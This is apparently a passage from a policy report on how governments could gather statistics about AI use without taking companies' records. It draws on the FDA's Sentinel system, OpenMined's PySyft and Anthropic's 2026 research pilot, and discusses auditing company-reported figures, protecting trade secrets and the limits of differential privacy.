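In a pilot described in GDS's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), England's disease registration service and the US National Cancer Institute used real records to study extremely rare childhood tumours together. English patients' data stayed under the health service's control. Joint analysis is especially valuable for such diseases because one country may have too few cases to study. It would also be valuable for rare accidents involving AI if each company had seen only one or two.

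### Sending the question to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the safety of medicines after they go on sale through its Sentinel system, the best-known example of an agency leaving records with the organisations that hold them. The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* describes the steps in this monitoring.

1. Each data partner, such as a health insurer, converts its records into a common format and keeps them behind its own firewall.
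2. An operations centre sends every partner the same program, which might count the patients who had severe bleeding after starting a particular drug.
3. Each partner runs the program and returns the results, usually as totals. If the FDA needs details of individual patients, the partner removes names and other direct identifiers first.
4. The centre combines the results and gives them to the FDA, in most cases without identifying the partners.

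Sentinel's records covered 128.7 million people with active insurance in April 2024, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). After a manufacturer stopped distributing injectable methotrexate, a cancer drug, in March 2023, the FDA used Sentinel to check which patients were going without it. Use of the drug changed little among children but declined among adults. A government could study dependence on AI suppliers in a similar way. After a long outage at one model host, it could ask the other hosts whether hospitals had switched to them.

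The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) reports that between 2016 and 2021 the FDA considered using the main Sentinel system for 330 safety concerns and found it insufficient for 197. Common reasons were that insurance claims lacked clinical detail, that nobody had tested a reliable way to recognise the illness in the records, and that the records weren't linked to other data. API logs have a similar gap, since they don't record what happened to the patient.

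The data could also be months old, because partners updated their records every three to 12 months, although a smaller group began updating every month or two during the pandemic. Sentinel also can't simply count people, because a person who changes insurer may get a second identifier, just as several hosts could not tell how many people used more than one chatbot.

The FDA now plans to abandon the distributed design. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, the next version of Sentinel will hold all the data on one central platform. The agency's staff will analyse the data directly and depend less on outside experts. A March 2026 notice, the FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research*, describes a data broker that would acquire records, remove identifying details and deliver them to a government-owned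 platform. The change suggests that convenience and richer data can outweigh the advantages of leaving records where they are. AI companies might reasonably fear that the government would later demand their records too, and agree to answer questions only if the law prevented it.

#### Outside questions about AI companies' data

Some technology companies have let outsiders query their systems in this way. According to the British government's page on *OpenMined*, a company loads data onto a server running the non-profit's PySyft software, and a researcher sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the data. OpenMined's *PySyft featured in UK DSIT Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques* names LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion among the platforms that have used the software.

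Anthropic's 2026 pilot applied the idea to chatbot use. Three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each studied a sample of about 250,000 conversations, which stayed on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's staff checked every written description of a group of conversations before sharing it, and removed or altered fewer than 5% in each study. The company could review the researchers' work for accuracy, privacy, misuse and confidential information, but could not stop them from publishing unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved people giving Claude consequential work, such as legal or financial tasks.

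The method's weakness is that nobody can check the answers against the conversations. If a question asks what went wrong in each chat and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every chat. The researchers therefore tried their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could read the originals. Because people use Claude for more serious work than those chats contain, some questions that had worked in the trial gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of answers from the Oxford group because it suspected the question was badly worded.

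Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive, and is still deciding how far to expand it. A statistical office's task would be easier in one respect, because it could test a few questions thoroughly and then repeat them every quarter. But the pilot excluded the company's business and API customers, so it could not have shown how hospitals use Claude through their software.

### False figures, trade secrets and dangerous users

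None of these safeguards can show that a company's figures are true. If host C in the earlier example had processed 60 billion tokens but entered 30 billion, the calculation would still give 160 billion. The lie would also be harder to notice because nobody else sees C's figure. A secure enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the company gave it all the records. Sentinel's staff and partners check data quality together, which should catch many mistakes. But an insurer has little reason to hide a drug's side effects, while an AI company might benefit from hiding how many people misuse its model.

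Officials can check a host's reported figures against another party's records, such as a cloud provider's bills. Suppose a host reports that it processes 10 billion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion parameters. That requires about 2 × 10^21 operations a day, which 58 chips could perform if each averaged 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. If the host's cloud bill shows 5,800 chips, officials should ask what the others were doing. The difference would justify looking further, but it wouldn't prove that the host lied, because the host may have been training a new model.

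An auditor could also take a random sample of customers from the host's payment records and check whether each one appears in the data the host submitted. If the host had left out 10% of its customers, a sample of 30 would miss all of the omitted customers only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The auditor would have to see customers' names, so the government would need to protect those names under the same confidentiality law as the statistics.

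Safeguards for individual records don't protect trade secrets by default. Differential privacy can hide one account in a host's total but still show competitors that the host's health care business has doubled. To hide the host's entire contribution, the publisher would have to treat the host as a single account, and the noise would exceed anything the host had contributed. Secure computation hides each company's figure better if several companies of similar size take part. If one of them had 90% of the market, the combined total would reveal roughly how much it sold. When officials query the data, someone has to decide which queries would reveal too much, and if the company decides, it may refuse queries whose answers would merely embarrass it.

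Officials also cannot use protected statistics to find a dangerous user. Suppose a host publishes one count of the accounts that asked how to make a particular poison, with ε = 1. The noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. If ten accounts had asked, the published count might be 9 or 12, and officials would know that some accounts had almost certainly asked, but not whose they were. If only one account had asked, officials could not tell whether any had. If the host spread the same yearly privacy budget over 52 weekly counts, the standard deviation would be about 74, and the noise would hide even a group of ten.
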